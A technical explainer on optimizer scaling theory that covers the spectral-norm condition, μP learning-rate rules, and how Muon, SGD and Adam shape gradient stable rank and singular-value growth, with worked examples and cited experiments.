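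Suppose the update is semi-orthogonal, so all 1,024 of its singular values equal one. It needs to be multiplied by 2. Its Frobenius norm is then $2\sqrt{1024} = 64$, and since it has 4,194,304 entries, its RMS entry is $64/2048 \approx 0.031$. The table compares this matrix with two others of the same shape and spectral norm.

| | Semi-orthogonal, times 2 | Random Gaussian | One direction only |
|---|---|---|---|
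| Spectral norm | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Frobenius norm | 64 | 42.7 | 2 |
| RMS entry | 0.031 | 0.021 | 0.001 |
| Stable rank | 1,024 | 455 | 1 |

All three meet the condition equally well, although their entries differ in size by a factor of up to 32. The condition fixes only the largest singular value, up to a constant factor, and the other 1,023 can lie anywhere between zero and that value. It therefore doesn't favor a flat spectrum over a steep one, in the update or in the weights.

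### From spectral norms to learning rates

Yang and colleagues work out how the spectral norms of the matrices depend on width and build the correction into each layer's initialization and learning rate. This avoids computing every matrix's spectral norm and rescaling at each training step, which would take a lot of computation.

The initialization follows from the formula for the spectral norm of a Gaussian matrix, $\sigma_\ell(\sqrt{n_\ell} + \sqrt{n_{\ell-1}})$. Setting this equal to the target and dropping constants gives a standard deviation proportional to $1/\sqrt{\text{fan-in}}$ in layers with at least as many outputs as inputs, and to $\sqrt{\text{fan-out}}/\text{fan-in}$ in layers with fewer outputs than inputs.

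For the learning rate, one needs the size of the gradient. An update of the right size changes the network's output, and hence the loss, by an amount of order 1. To first order, the change in the loss is the inner product of the update and the gradient. Under SGD the two are proportional, and since both are close to rank one, the inner product is about the product of their spectral norms. The gradient's spectral norm must therefore be $\Theta(\sqrt{n_{\ell-1}/n_\ell})$, and turning it into an update of norm $\Theta(\sqrt{n_\ell/n_{\ell-1}})$ takes a learning rate of

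$$\eta_\ell = \Theta\!\left(\frac{n_\ell}{n_{\ell-1}}\right).$$

These are the rules of maximal update parametrization, or μP, which Greg Yang and Edward Hu had earlier derived with much more complicated mathematics, by tracking the distributions of activations in infinitely wide networks. In a network with hidden width $n$ and a fixed number of outputs, the SGD learning rate of the hidden layers does not change with $n$, while the final layer's learning rate and initial standard deviation both shrink as $1/n$.

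The initialization is the same for every optimizer, but the learning rate depends on how large the optimizer's raw steps are. Gupta and colleagues calculated the learning rate for Adam by treating its step as a matrix of signs. Such a matrix has Frobenius norm $\sqrt{\text{fan-in}\cdot\text{fan-out}}$, and its spectral norm is about the same if it is close to rank one. The same calculation works for the versions of Muon that multiply the update by different factors.

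| Optimizer | Spectral norm of the step at learning rate 1 | Learning rate that meets the condition |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | $\sqrt{\text{fan-in}/\text{fan-out}}$ | Proportional to fan-out/fan-in |
| Adam | $\sqrt{\text{fan-in}\cdot\text{fan-out}}$ | Proportional to 1/fan-in |
| Muon, factor $\sqrt{\text{fan-out}/\text{fan-in}}$ | $\sqrt{\text{fan-out}/\text{fan-in}}$ | Constant |
| Muon, factor $0.2\sqrt{\max(m,n)}$ | $0.2\sqrt{\max(m,n)}$ | Proportional to $1/\sqrt{\text{width}}$ in square layers |

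The last row is the scaling from Liu and colleagues, which still requires a lower learning rate in wider models.

### Scaling rules that fail the condition

Most deep learning systems use standard parametrization, which sets $\sigma_\ell = 1/\sqrt{\text{fan-in}}$ and uses the same learning rate for every layer. This makes the final layer too large at initialization. If it has $n$ inputs and one output, its spectral norm is about 1 instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$. This does no harm at first because random weights are almost perpendicular to the input. Training then aligns the weights with the input, and the output can grow by a factor of up to $\sqrt{n}$.

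Neural tangent parametrization, which theorists like because it makes very wide networks easy to analyze, has the same initialization but a learning rate of 1/fan-in. The oversized final layer makes the gradients in the hidden layers $\sqrt{n}$ times too large, but the learning rate there is $n$ times too small. The updates are therefore $\sqrt{n}$ times too small, and feature learning disappears as the network gets wider.

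Another family of methods keeps the Frobenius norm of each update proportional to that of the weights. For an $n \times n$ matrix of random weights, the Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{n}$ times the spectral norm, up to a constant, but for an update close to rank one the two norms are nearly equal. Matching Frobenius norms therefore makes the update's spectral norm too large by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$. Muon doesn't have this problem because the Frobenius norm of an orthogonalized update is $\sqrt{n}$ times its spectral norm, as it is for the weights, up to a constant. A Frobenius rule and a spectral rule then give the same dependence on width.

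Yang and colleagues compared μP with neural tangent parametrization in networks with three weight matrices and hidden widths from 16 to 4,096. They trained each network for 10,000 steps to tell airplanes from cars in 200 small images. Under μP, the relative changes in the activations and in the hidden weights' spectral norm stayed roughly constant as the width $n$ increased. Under neural tangent parametrization, both fell as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The agreement with their theory surprised the researchers, because the theory strictly covers only a number of steps that is small compared with the width.

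The relative change in Frobenius norm can shrink with width even when the change in spectral norm is constant, because a few directions can change enough to matter while the average entry barely changes. Whether the weights of very wide networks hardly move during training, as people often say, therefore depends on the norm.

### Which half of the condition Muon satisfies

Muon meets the condition on updates when it scales them by $\sqrt{\text{fan-out}/\text{fan-in}}$, because orthogonalization first sets their largest singular value to about one, whatever the gradient. There is therefore no need to estimate how the gradient's norm depends on width. The lower bound is also easier to prove. If the layer has at least as many outputs as inputs and the momentum has full rank, an exactly orthogonalized update scales the norm of every input by the same factor, so the bound no longer depends on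 alignment. This holds only approximately with Newton-Schulz.

The weight half of the condition holds at initialization, but Muon's step does not maintain it, since many updates in the same direction add up. Zhao (2026), in *Towards a Principled Muon under μP*, argues that earlier versions of Muon either enforce the condition only for a single step or near initialization, or need repeated, computationally intensive normalization of the weights. Zhao's alternative, Muon++, removes the weight matrix's top pair of singular vectors from the momentum before orthogonalizing it. The largest singular value of the weights then stays constant as long as the step is smaller than the gap between the first and second singular values. Zhao considers this good enough for hidden sizes up to about 4,096, but the gap can shrink toward zero in larger matrices.

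Weight decay gives a looser guarantee with no extra computation. If each update has spectral norm $\sqrt{\text{fan-out}/\text{fan-in}}$ before it is multiplied by the learning rate, and the decay strength is $\lambda$, the weights' spectral norm can't settle above $\sqrt{\text{fan-out}/\text{fan-in}}/\lambda$. This ceiling scales correctly with the layer's shape, but for $\lambda = 0.1$ it is ten times the target. Pot, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026) also treat weight decay as a constraint on the weights' norm when they analyze Scion, a close relative of Muon, in *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers*.

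### Learning-rate transfer with Muon

Learning-rate transfer means that the best learning rate approaches a nonzero constant as width increases. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) gave a formal proof of transfer, which earlier work had justified only heuristically. For Scion with weight decay, Pot and colleagues proved that the best learning rate doesn't depend on hidden width. They also observed transfer in a small language model, an image transformer and an image network without attention.

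Essential AI ran what it describes as the first test of μP with Muon on large language models. It fixed the depth at 34 layers and increased the width from 256 to 2,560, searching a finer but smaller grid of learning rates and weight decays each time the width doubled. The best settings changed little between widths, and the drift shrank in proportion to one over the width. The 3.7-billion-parameter model trained with the resulting settings reached a lower loss than all the narrower ones.

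This is good evidence that transfer works in practice, but weaker evidence for the spectral condition. Essential AI used AdamW's learning-rate rule, 1/fan-in, together with the $0.2\sqrt{\max(m,n)}$ factor. By the arithmetic above, the spectral norm of the updates then falls as $1/\sqrt{\text{width}}$, or by a factor of about 3 over the range tested, whereas the condition requires it to stay constant.

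One possible explanation is that Muon isn't very sensitive to the learning rate. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) reports that the best learning rate for GPT-2 models trained with Muon shifted noticeably between widths, but the loss curves were so flat that reusing the narrow model's value raised the loss very little. If so, successful transfer is a weak test of any particular scaling rule.

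Two 2026 papers used the factor that the condition prescribes. Gupta and colleagues found that Muon's best learning rate carried over between Llama 2 models of increasing width. In *Spectral Allocation*, Wu, Yu and colleagues tuned Muon and their own variants of it at 124 million parameters and reused the settings in models of up to 1 billion.

For Adam, alignment also may not explain transfer at all. A 2025 study by Kosson and others, cited by Pot and colleagues, found that the alignment assumptions behind μP hold only briefly at the start of large-scale training, and that weight decay keeps the changes in activations stable across widths for most of the rest. This should be less of a problem for Muon, because its updates stretch most directions by similar amounts.

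Real models also get deeper as they get wider, and how to scale with depth is less settled than how to scale with width. In a transformer, each block adds its output to a running sum, so Zheng and colleagues derive an extra factor of one over the number of blocks. In their GPT-2-style models, this rule gave stable training and reliable transfer, while standard parametrization and an older rule called Depth-μP often failed. Depth-μP worked better in *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), which used MuonH, a version of Muon that keeps the weights on a hypersphere. As depth went from 8 to 24 and width increased in proportion, the best learning rate stayed between 0.014 and 0.016 with Depth-μP but fell from 0.016 to 0.008 without it, though the best loss at each size was about the same either way.

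The spectral-norm condition does not explain why Muon trains faster. Wu and colleagues note that controlling the spectral norm explains stable training and learning-rate transfer, but does not account for the curvature of the loss along different singular directions, a factor they consider more directly relevant to speed.

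## The low stable rank of gradients and its role in the argument

The proof of the spectral-norm condition requires each update to stretch a layer's inputs by a factor close to the update's spectral norm. This always holds for a single training example, because the gradient is a rank-one outer product $g h^\top$ of the backpropagated gradient $g$ and the layer's input $h$. A language model's batch, however, contains a million tokens or more. The 2023 argument covers batches by relying on updates that stay close to low rank, a property that Muon removes.

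### From one example to a batch

The gradient of a batch of $B$ examples is an average of outer products, so an SGD step changes the layer's output on example $i$ by

$$\Delta W h_i = -\frac{\eta}{B}\Big(\|h_i\|^2 g_i + \sum_{b\neq i}(h_b^\top h_i)\, g_b\Big).$$

The first term comes from the example itself, and the sum is interference from the other examples. Yang and colleagues assume that the interference doesn't cancel the first term. If the examples also have gradients of similar size, the first term alone gives at least $1/B$ of the maximum possible stretch. This fraction is constant for a fixed batch size, as the proof requires, but with a million tokens it is too small to be useful. In practice, the argument depends on the alignment being much better than this worst case.

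Yang and colleagues computed gradients for small networks with 300-unit hidden layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Even for large batches, the gradients' stable rank stayed below 10 and the updates' alignment with the inputs hardly fell. The layer's inputs and the backpropagated gradients, each stacked into a matrix, also had low stable rank.

In the Llama-style language models that Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) trained with AdamW, by contrast, alignment soon fell and came to depend on width. Their paper, *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, explains this with the formula above. If the examples were independent, each interference term would be weaker than the example's own term by a factor of about $\sqrt{\text{fan-in}}$, but the sum of $B$ such terms would be $\sqrt{B}$ times larger than a single one. Interference therefore dominates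 once the batch is much larger than the width, and their batches had 1,048,576 tokens while their widths were at most 6,144. Alignment stays high early in training because the examples' gradients are correlated then.

However, Kosson and colleagues divide by the update's Frobenius norm, while the proof divides by its spectral norm. Their measure equals the proof's measure divided by the square root of the update's stable rank, so a fall in their measure could mean that inputs no longer line up with the update's strongest directions, or only that the update's stable rank has risen.

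### What a high stable rank would break

An update with a high stable rank wouldn't necessarily break the lower bound on the change in activations. Random initial weights have a high stable rank, yet they stretch almost any input by a sizable fraction of their spectral norm. If an update resembled such a random matrix and had the right spectral norm, the activations would still change by the right amount.

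However, the learning-rate rules would fail. Adam's 1/fan-in rule relies on the step being a matrix of signs close to rank one. With 4,096 inputs and outputs, such a matrix has a spectral norm of about 4,096. If the signs looked random, the spectral norm would be only about $2\sqrt{4096} = 128$, and the same learning rate would make the update 32 times too small. For SGD, the inner product of gradient and update is the product of their spectral norms times the stable rank $r$, so the rule would need a learning rate $r$ times higher to produce the same change in the loss. Tuning corrects for such factors if they are the same at every width, but if $r$ grows with width, the best learning rate no longer transfers.

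Low stable rank isn't enough for the lower bound either. The RMS stretch over random input directions is $\sqrt{r/\text{fan-in}}$ times the maximum, where $r$ is the stable rank. With $r = 10$ and 4,096 inputs, that is only 5% of the maximum. Yang and colleagues therefore also need the updates to be aligned with the inputs.

### The lower bound for orthogonalized updates

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that Newton-Schulz turns the single-example gradient $gh^\top$ into a multiple of itself. Orthogonalizing therefore changes only the length of the update, which stays aligned with the input, so the spectral condition still applies. The same reasoning works for any fixed batch size and number of steps as the width goes to infinity.

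Real training is far from this limit. After $t$ steps, the update's stable rank can't exceed the smaller of the width and $tB$. With millions of tokens per batch, the width is the smaller of the two from the first step, and orthogonalization pushes the stable rank toward the width.

In a layer with at least as many outputs as inputs, the lower bound no longer requires alignment, because an exactly orthogonalized update of full rank stretches every input equally. With five Newton-Schulz iterations, every input gets at least 58% of the maximum stretch if all the update's singular values lie between 0.7 and 1.2. Inputs along very weak momentum directions can get less, because the iterations may leave those singular values below 0.7.

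A layer with fewer outputs than inputs gives a weaker guarantee. With 4,096 inputs and 1,024 outputs, an orthogonalized update has no effect on the layer's output for a 3,072-dimensional space of inputs. The RMS stretch over random directions is still half the maximum, at any width with the same ratio of inputs to outputs, but a particular input could be stretched much less. In an output head with a fixed number of outputs, this fraction would shrink toward zero as the model widened, but developers usually train the head with AdamW.

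So the lower bound mostly still holds, but for a different reason. In a layer with 1,024 inputs, a one-example SGD update typically changes the output for a random input 1/32 as much as for the input that produced the gradient, if both inputs have the same norm. A full-rank Muon update changes both outputs by the same amount. The direction of the change still depends on the data, but you can no longer tell from its size whether the network has learned anything about that input. The definition of feature learning refers only to size, so a Muon update can satisfy it for inputs unrelated to the batch.

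Gupta and colleagues include low-rank updates in their general assumptions, but their learning rate for Muon uses only the fact that an orthogonal matrix has spectral norm 1. Kosson and colleagues suggest that Muon's alignment is low and constant over time, which might explain why Muon needs less learning-rate warmup (a gradual increase at the start of training). The alignment in the example above is 1/32 for every input by their Frobenius measure, and 1 by the spectral measure.

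The loss of low rank does cause problems for some optimizers related to Muon. Several of them fix the RMS entry of the update after flattening its spectrum, which makes the spectral norm too small by a factor of the square root of the stable rank. Qiu and colleagues trained transformers with widths from 128 to 4,096 and found that the best learning rate for these optimizers increased with width. The stable rank of the updates was independent of width at first but grew with width later in training. Setting each update's spectral norm explicitly improved learning-rate transfer across widths and takes only two matrix-vector multiplications per layer per step.

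### When a spectral step promises more than a gradient step

Muon's large movements along weak directions could still be a waste. Davis and Drusvyatskiy derive a condition for when they pay off. Take a layer $W$ and stack its inputs for $N$ examples as the columns of a matrix $A$. For the squared-error loss $\frac{1}{2N}\|WA - Y\|_F^2$ with targets $Y$, changing $W$ by $\Delta$ gives exactly

$$\mathcal{L}(W+\Delta) = \mathcal{L}(W) + \langle G,\Delta\rangle + \frac{1}{2N}\|\Delta A\|_F^2.$$

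The quadratic term limits how far one can step before the loss rises again. Two inequalities bound it using only the size of $\Delta$:

$$\|\Delta A\|_F \le \|A\|_2\,\|\Delta\|_F \quad\text{and}\quad \|\Delta A\|_F \le \|A\|_F\,\|\Delta\|_2.$$

The first leads to ordinary gradient descent. With $\Delta = -tG$, the loss falls by at least

$$t\|G\|_F^2 - \frac{t^2}{2N}\|A\|_2^2\,\|G\|_F^2,$$

which is largest at $t = N/\|A\|_2^2$. The second inequality leads to the spectral step $\Delta = -tO$, where $O$ is the orthogonalized gradient. Since $\langle G,O\rangle = \|G\|_{\mathrm{nuc}}$ and $\|O\|_2 = 1$, the loss falls by at least

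$$t\|G\|_{\mathrm{nuc}} - \frac{t^2}{2N}\|A\|_F^2,$$

which is largest at $t = N\|G\|_{\mathrm{nuc}}/\|A\|_F^2$. The two guaranteed decreases are

$$\frac{N\|G\|_F^2}{2\|A\|_2^2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{N\|G\|_{\mathrm{nuc}}^2}{2\|A\|_F^2}.$$

Dividing the second by the first gives the gradient's nuclear rank over the stable rank of the activations. The spectral step therefore promises more whenever

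$$\frac{\|G\|_{\mathrm{nuc}}^2}{\|G\|_F^2} \ge \frac{\|A\|_F^2}{\|A\|_2^2}.$$

A larger guaranteed decrease for the spectral step doesn't ensure a lower loss, because the gradient step can achieve up to twice its own guaranteed decrease. If the nuclear rank is at least twice the stable rank, the spectral step is guaranteed to reach a loss no higher than this gradient step does.

Intuitively, activations with low stable rank are much larger along one direction than along the others. A gradient step must be short enough to be safe even if it lies entirely along that direction, so progress along the others is slow. A spectral step limits movement in each direction separately. Davis and Drusvyatskiy extend the condition to multilayer networks and transformers, where it compares each layer's gradient with the activations entering that layer.

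### Why activations have low stable rank

Many activation functions produce outputs with a positive average, so the activation vectors share a large component. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, so its output for a standard Gaussian input has a mean of $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ and a mean square of 1/2. When there are many examples, the stable rank of the activation matrix is at most about the ratio of the mean square to the squared mean, which is $\pi$, however wide the layer is. The shared component need not carry any information about the task, so low stable rank doesn't imply that a network has found a few important features.

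Gated activations such as SwiGLU, which multiply two different projections of the input, have a mean close to zero at initialization. Their stable rank grows with width, and the condition can fail. Davis and Drusvyatskiy trained one layer on fixed random features. The spectral method was much faster than gradient descent with ReLU features, but gradient descent was faster with SwiGLU features, where the gradient's nuclear rank fell below the activations' stable rank.

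They also reexamine results from Wang and colleagues, who switched parts of a 160-million-parameter language model from Adam to Muon.

| Optimizer | Validation loss, ordinary feed-forward layers | Validation loss, gated feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|
| Adam for all | 3.924 | 3.884 |
| Muon for the feed-forward output matrix only | 3.702 | 3.784 |
| Muon for all attention and feed-forward matrices | 3.565 | 3.513 |

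The output matrix, which receives these activations, accounts for about 62% of the total improvement in the ordinary model but only 27% in the gated one, which fits the theory. But the total improvement is slightly larger in the gated model (0.371 against 0.359), so gating doesn't make Muon less useful overall.

### A gradient can be both low-rank and spread out

Yang and colleagues need gradients to have low rank, while Davis and Drusvyatskiy need them to have high rank. There is no contradiction, because they use different measures. Consider a gradient with one singular value of 1 and a thousand of 0.03. Its squared Frobenius norm is $1 + 1000\times 0.0009 = 1.9$ and its nuclear norm is $1 + 1000\times 0.03 = 31$. Therefore

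$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{1.9}{1^2} = 1.9, \qquad \text{nuclear rank} = \frac{31^2}{1.9} \approx 506.$$

The top direction accounts for over half of the squared Frobenius norm but only 3% of the nuclear norm. To first order, an SGD step with spectral norm $\eta$ lowers the loss by $1.9\eta$, and an orthogonalized step with the same spectral norm lowers it by $31\eta$, about 16 times as much. Nearly all of the orthogonalized step's decrease comes from the thousand weak directions.

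The weak directions are also strong enough for Newton-Schulz to amplify. Five iterations turn the singular value of 1 into about 1.07 and each 0.03 into about 0.73, so the ratio between them shrinks from 33 to 1.5. The stable rank of the update rises from 1.9 to several hundred.

### Measurements in NanoGPT

Davis and Drusvyatskiy measured both sides of their condition while training a small language model from the modded-NanoGPT project with Muon. The activations after the nonlinearity in the feed-forward layers had stable ranks far below the maximum of 3,072, and the normalized activations entering the attention and feed-forward matrices also had low stable rank throughout training. The gradients of the feed-forward, query, key and attention-output matrices kept large nuclear ranks, while those of the value matrices had more modest ones. The condition held by a wide margin for the matrices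 inside the transformer blocks.

The margin was smaller for the two matrices that developers usually train with AdamW rather than Muon. For the output head, the gradient's nuclear rank averaged about 43 over the last 1,000 steps. For the embedding, it rose from roughly 100 to 400. The embedding's input is a matrix of one-hot vectors. The stable rank of this matrix, which is one over the frequency of the most common token, was about 26, so that token made up nearly 4% of the text.

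By these numbers, a spectral step on the embedding should have made between 4 and 15 times as much progress as a gradient step, yet using Muon for the embedding barely changed the loss curves. The condition seems to rank the layers correctly, but the size of the ratio poorly predicts how much Muon will help.

### Limits of the comparison

Davis and Drusvyatskiy call their condition a geometric heuristic because it compares the spectral step with plain gradient descent, while the practical alternative is AdamW. Adam rescales each weight's update and may already have some of the spectral step's advantage. The spectral step in the derivation also has a length proportional to the gradient's nuclear norm, whereas Muon's step length doesn't depend on the gradient's size.

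Noise can also raise the nuclear rank, because random differences between examples in a small batch spread over many directions. The guarantees concern only the loss on the examples that produced the gradient, so a high nuclear rank doesn't show that the weak directions are useful for the rest of the data.

The guarantees also cover only a single step. In simplified regression models, Davis and Drusvyatskiy proved that the nuclear rank stays high for a substantial part of training. *Training-Loss Guarantees for Muon with Finite-Step Newton–Schulz Orthogonalization* (2026) analyzes many steps and includes an experiment that trains one layer of a small network on the full dataset. The experiment measures $\langle G,O\rangle/\|G\|_F$, which equals the square root of the nuclear rank when orthogonalization is exact and there is no momentum. This ratio fell during training even without momentum,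 which suggests that the gradient became less spread out and the advantage of a spectral step shrank.

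## How singular values grow under SGD, Adam and Muon

How much an update changes each singular value of the weights depends on how the update aligns with the weights' singular vectors. An update with equal singular values can therefore change the weights' singular values by different amounts.

### The first-order rule

Take a singular value $\sigma$ of $W$ with singular vectors $u$ and $v$, so that $\sigma = u^\top W v$. When training adds a small matrix $\Delta W$, the singular vectors change too, and

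$$\Delta\sigma \approx u^\top \Delta W\, v + (\Delta u)^\top W v + u^\top W\, \Delta v.$$

Since $Wv = \sigma u$ and $u^\top W = \sigma v^\top$, the last two terms are $\sigma(\Delta u)^\top u$ and $\sigma v^\top \Delta v$. To first order, a vector that keeps its length can only move perpendicular to itself, so both terms vanish:

$$\Delta\sigma \approx u^\top \Delta W\, v.$$

In the simplest case, the weights and the gradient share their singular vectors. Suppose

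$$G = -\left(10\,u_1v_1^\top + 1\,u_2v_2^\top + 0.1\,u_3v_3^\top\right),$$

where the minus sign means that the loss falls as the three singular values of the weights grow. With a learning rate of 0.01 and no momentum, one step changes them as follows.

| | $\Delta\sigma_1$ | $\Delta\sigma_2$ | $\Delta\sigma_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Muon, exact orthogonalization | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

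The learning rates of SGD and Muon aren't comparable, so only the ratios between each optimizer's three singular-value changes matter. These are 100 : 10 : 1 for SGD and 1 : 1 : 1 for Muon. Five Newton-Schulz iterations would keep Muon's three changes within 2% of each other.

### Adam's dependence on the coordinate axes

If you rotate the input and output spaces of a layer, the updates of SGD and Muon rotate in the same way, so the singular values change exactly as they would without the rotation. Adam rescales each entry separately, and a rotation changes the entries, so the singular values can change differently under Adam.

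Suppose a gradient has a strong component of strength 10 in a single entry and a weak component of strength 1 spread evenly over a separate 100 × 100 block, so that each entry of the block is 0.01. With a sign step (Adam without its running averages), the strong singular value grows by $\eta$ and the weak one by $100\eta$, because a 100 × 100 block of ones has a singular value of 100. If the strong component is spread over the block and the weak one is in the single entry, the strong singular value grows by $100\eta$ and the weak one by $\eta$.

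| Growth of strong : weak | SGD | Muon | Sign step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong in one entry, weak spread out | 10 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 1 : 100 |
| Strong spread out, weak in one entry | 10 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 100 : 1 |

Adam can therefore equalize growth, exaggerate the differences or reverse them. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, add that under Adam the singular vectors of the weights may not stay aligned with those of the data, even if they start out aligned. They also point out that in a diagonal network, sign descent has exactly the same dynamics as simplified Muon. However, such a network puts each component on its own coordinate axis, which is the case most favorable to equal growth.

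### Gradient descent learns strong components first

The first-order rule covers a single step, so theorists use deep linear networks to follow singular values through a whole training run. These networks multiply the input by several weight matrices with no nonlinearity in between. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) solved the training dynamics of these networks and found long plateaus in the loss, followed by rapid drops.

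Take two layers, with product $W_2W_1$, and inputs that are uncorrelated and have unit variance. The ideal product is then the correlation matrix between inputs and targets, $\sum_k s_k q_k r_k^\top$. Suppose the weights start out small and aligned with these components. If each layer has strength $a_k$ along component $k$, the product has singular value $\sigma_k = a_k^2$. The gradient for one layer contains the other layer's strength as a factor, so

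$$\frac{da_k}{dt} = a_k(s_k - a_k^2), \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \frac{d\sigma_k}{dt} = 2\sigma_k(s_k - \sigma_k).$$

While $\sigma_k$ is small, it grows like $e^{2s_kt}$, so components with a small target $s_k$ stay near zero long after those with a large target have grown. The network therefore learns the components one at a time, starting with the largest $s_k$. The loss plateaus near saddle points, where the network has learned some components completely and the others hardly at all. The gradient there is close to zero, although the loss could still fall.

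On this data, the stages appear only with more than one layer. A single layer follows $d\sigma_k/dt = s_k - \sigma_k$, so every component reaches half its target at the same time, $t = \ln 2$. A single layer can also show stages if the inputs vary more in some directions than in others.

### Simplified Muon learns them together

Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, worked out what happens under spectral descent, a simplified Muon with exact orthogonalization and no momentum. Dragutinović and colleagues rederived the result for the two-layer network and compared it with gradient descent. Orthogonalization replaces the rate $a_k(s_k - a_k^2)$ by 1 until the component reaches its target. If each singular value of the product starts at $\sigma_0$, then

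$$\sigma_k(t) = \min\left\{(\sqrt{\sigma_0} + t)^2,\; s_k\right\}.$$

All components grow at the same speed, and the weakest finish first because they have the least distance to cover. For a starting value of 0.001, the two formulas give these times until a component reaches half its target:

| Target | Gradient descent | Spectral descent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 23 | 0.19 |

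The columns use different units of time. When the strongest component is halfway to its target under gradient descent, the second has reached only 0.25% of its target. Under spectral descent, the other two components have already reached their targets when the strongest is halfway.

Vasudeva and colleagues showed that, under spectral descent with $L$ layers, the time to learn a component is proportional to the $L$-th root of its target value. A component with a target of 10 therefore takes 100 times as long to learn as one with a target of 0.1 when there is one layer, 10 times as long with two layers and about 3 times as long with four.

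Both methods end at the same product matrix in this model, so the final spectrum matches that of the data. Spectral descent gives a flatter spectrum only during training. When the second component has just reached its target, the singular values are (1, 1, 0.1), with a stable rank of 2.01. The final values are (10, 1, 0.1), with a stable rank of 1.01. In this model, lasting differences between optimizers can arise only if training stops early.

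When several solutions fit the training data, the optimizers can also reach different ones. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network with seven input sources and seven output destinations, all sharing one 64 × 64 hidden matrix. The task was to map four numbers to four vectors, and training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations of source and destination. SGD and spectral descent both fitted the training data perfectly. SGD found a hidden matrix of approximate rank 4, which also worked for the unseen combinations. Spectral descent found one with a much higher effective rank and did poorly on them.

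Attention shows a similar pattern. In a simplified linear version, Dragutinović and colleagues proved that gradient descent learns one head at a time, while spectral descent learns all heads at once. They then trained a small softmax transformer to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. With SGD, the model did almost as well on the unseen step of −2 as on the step of 2, but with Muon it did poorly on −2. However, Adam and AdamW failed too, and SGD's success disappeared when the researchers used cross-entropy loss or added layer normalization or feed-forward layers, all of which are standard in language models.

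### Constant speed and overshooting

Spectral descent doesn't slow down as a singular value approaches its target. In continuous time it stops exactly at the target, but a discrete step has a fixed length and can overshoot. Dragutinović and colleagues saw singular values oscillate around their targets, because orthogonalization turns even a tiny remaining error into a full-sized step. Momentum didn't stop the oscillations.

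Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer*, found the same behavior in a matrix-recovery problem. Simplified Muon kept its speed as it moved toward the solution along straight segments, while gradient descent slowed down. Muon's learning rate had to shrink along with the remaining error to prevent overshooting. When they trained a small language model on Shakespeare with a constant learning rate, Muon reduced the loss quickly for about 500 steps and then got stuck at a relatively high value. Learning-rate decay eased this problem but sacrificed some of Muon's early speed.

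### Digits and pixels

Dragutinović and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on images of handwritten digits to test whether the linear theory applies to nonlinear networks. Each training image had one extra lit pixel whose position revealed the digit, so the network could learn the digit's shape, the pixel's position, or both. This time they used the full Muon algorithm.

The SGD-trained network's accuracy on test images without the extra pixel stayed close to its ordinary test accuracy for much longer than the Muon-trained network's did, so it relied on shape alone for longer. On images in which the pixel indicated the wrong digit, the SGD network's answers followed the shape more often by the end of training, and the Muon network's followed the pixel more often. A linear classifier could read both features from the last hidden layer of either network, so both networks had learned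 both features but differed in how strongly they used each one.

These curves resemble what the linear theory would predict if shape were the stronger component. The match is only qualitative, because the researchers assumed the strengths of the two features instead of measuring them.

The extra pixel is a spurious feature, meaning it predicts the label in training but not in general. On digits without the pixel, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon when the training pixel was faint and a lower one when it was bright. This makes sense if SGD learns the dominant feature first, which helps unless that feature is spurious.

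The same explanation fits the seemingly opposite result of Vasudeva and colleagues. They trained networks on colored digits whose color matched the label 99% of the time, and Muon improved much earlier than momentum SGD on digits with the wrong color. Color was the dominant component of those images, so the spurious feature was the strong one. Equal growth might also help with rare facts, for a similar reason. Neither Muon nor SGD is always better with spurious features. In Vasudeva and colleagues' experiments, Adam did better than Muon on one language benchmark and about equally well on a benchmark of faces.

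### Noise and repulsion between singular values

Noise in minibatch gradients affects the singular values even when it averages to zero. For example, adding 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries of a diagonal matrix with singular values 1.01 and 1 changes the singular values to 1.016 and 0.994 and turns the singular vectors by 32 degrees. The first-order rule predicts no change in the singular values. Small perturbations easily mix two directions with similar singular values, and on average this mixing pushes the values apart.

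Olsen, Fatehmanesh and colleagues (2025), in *From SGD to Spectra*, describe this process with a stochastic differential equation. They assume that the noise is isotropic, which means equally strong and independent in every entry. For an $m \times n$ matrix with $m \ge n$, the equation has the form

$$d\sigma_k = \Big[-\eta\, u_k^\top(\nabla_W\mathcal{L})v_k + \eta D\Big(\frac{m-n}{\sigma_k} + \sum_{j\ne k}\frac{2\sigma_k}{\sigma_k^2-\sigma_j^2}\Big)\Big]dt + \sqrt{2\eta D}\;d\beta_k.$$

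The first term is the first-order rule for SGD. $D$ is the strength of the noise, and $\beta_k$ is a continuous random walk. (The paper prints slightly different constants inside the round brackets, but they give the wrong result for a matrix with one column, whose singular value is just the length of a vector.) Each term of the sum equals

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_k - \sigma_j} + \frac{1}{\sigma_k + \sigma_j},$$

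so the repulsion between two neighbors is inversely proportional to their gap.

Olsen and colleagues used their version of the equation to predict the eight largest singular values of one layer in a small network trained with SGD. The predictions were close until about batch 300 of 800, then drifted. They suspect that the isotropic-noise assumption caused the drift, since real SGD noise is stronger in some directions than in others. Their formula for the eventual distribution of singular values contains a factor of the form $e^{-c\sigma^2}$, so its tail falls faster than any power of $\sigma$, although they describe it as a power law.

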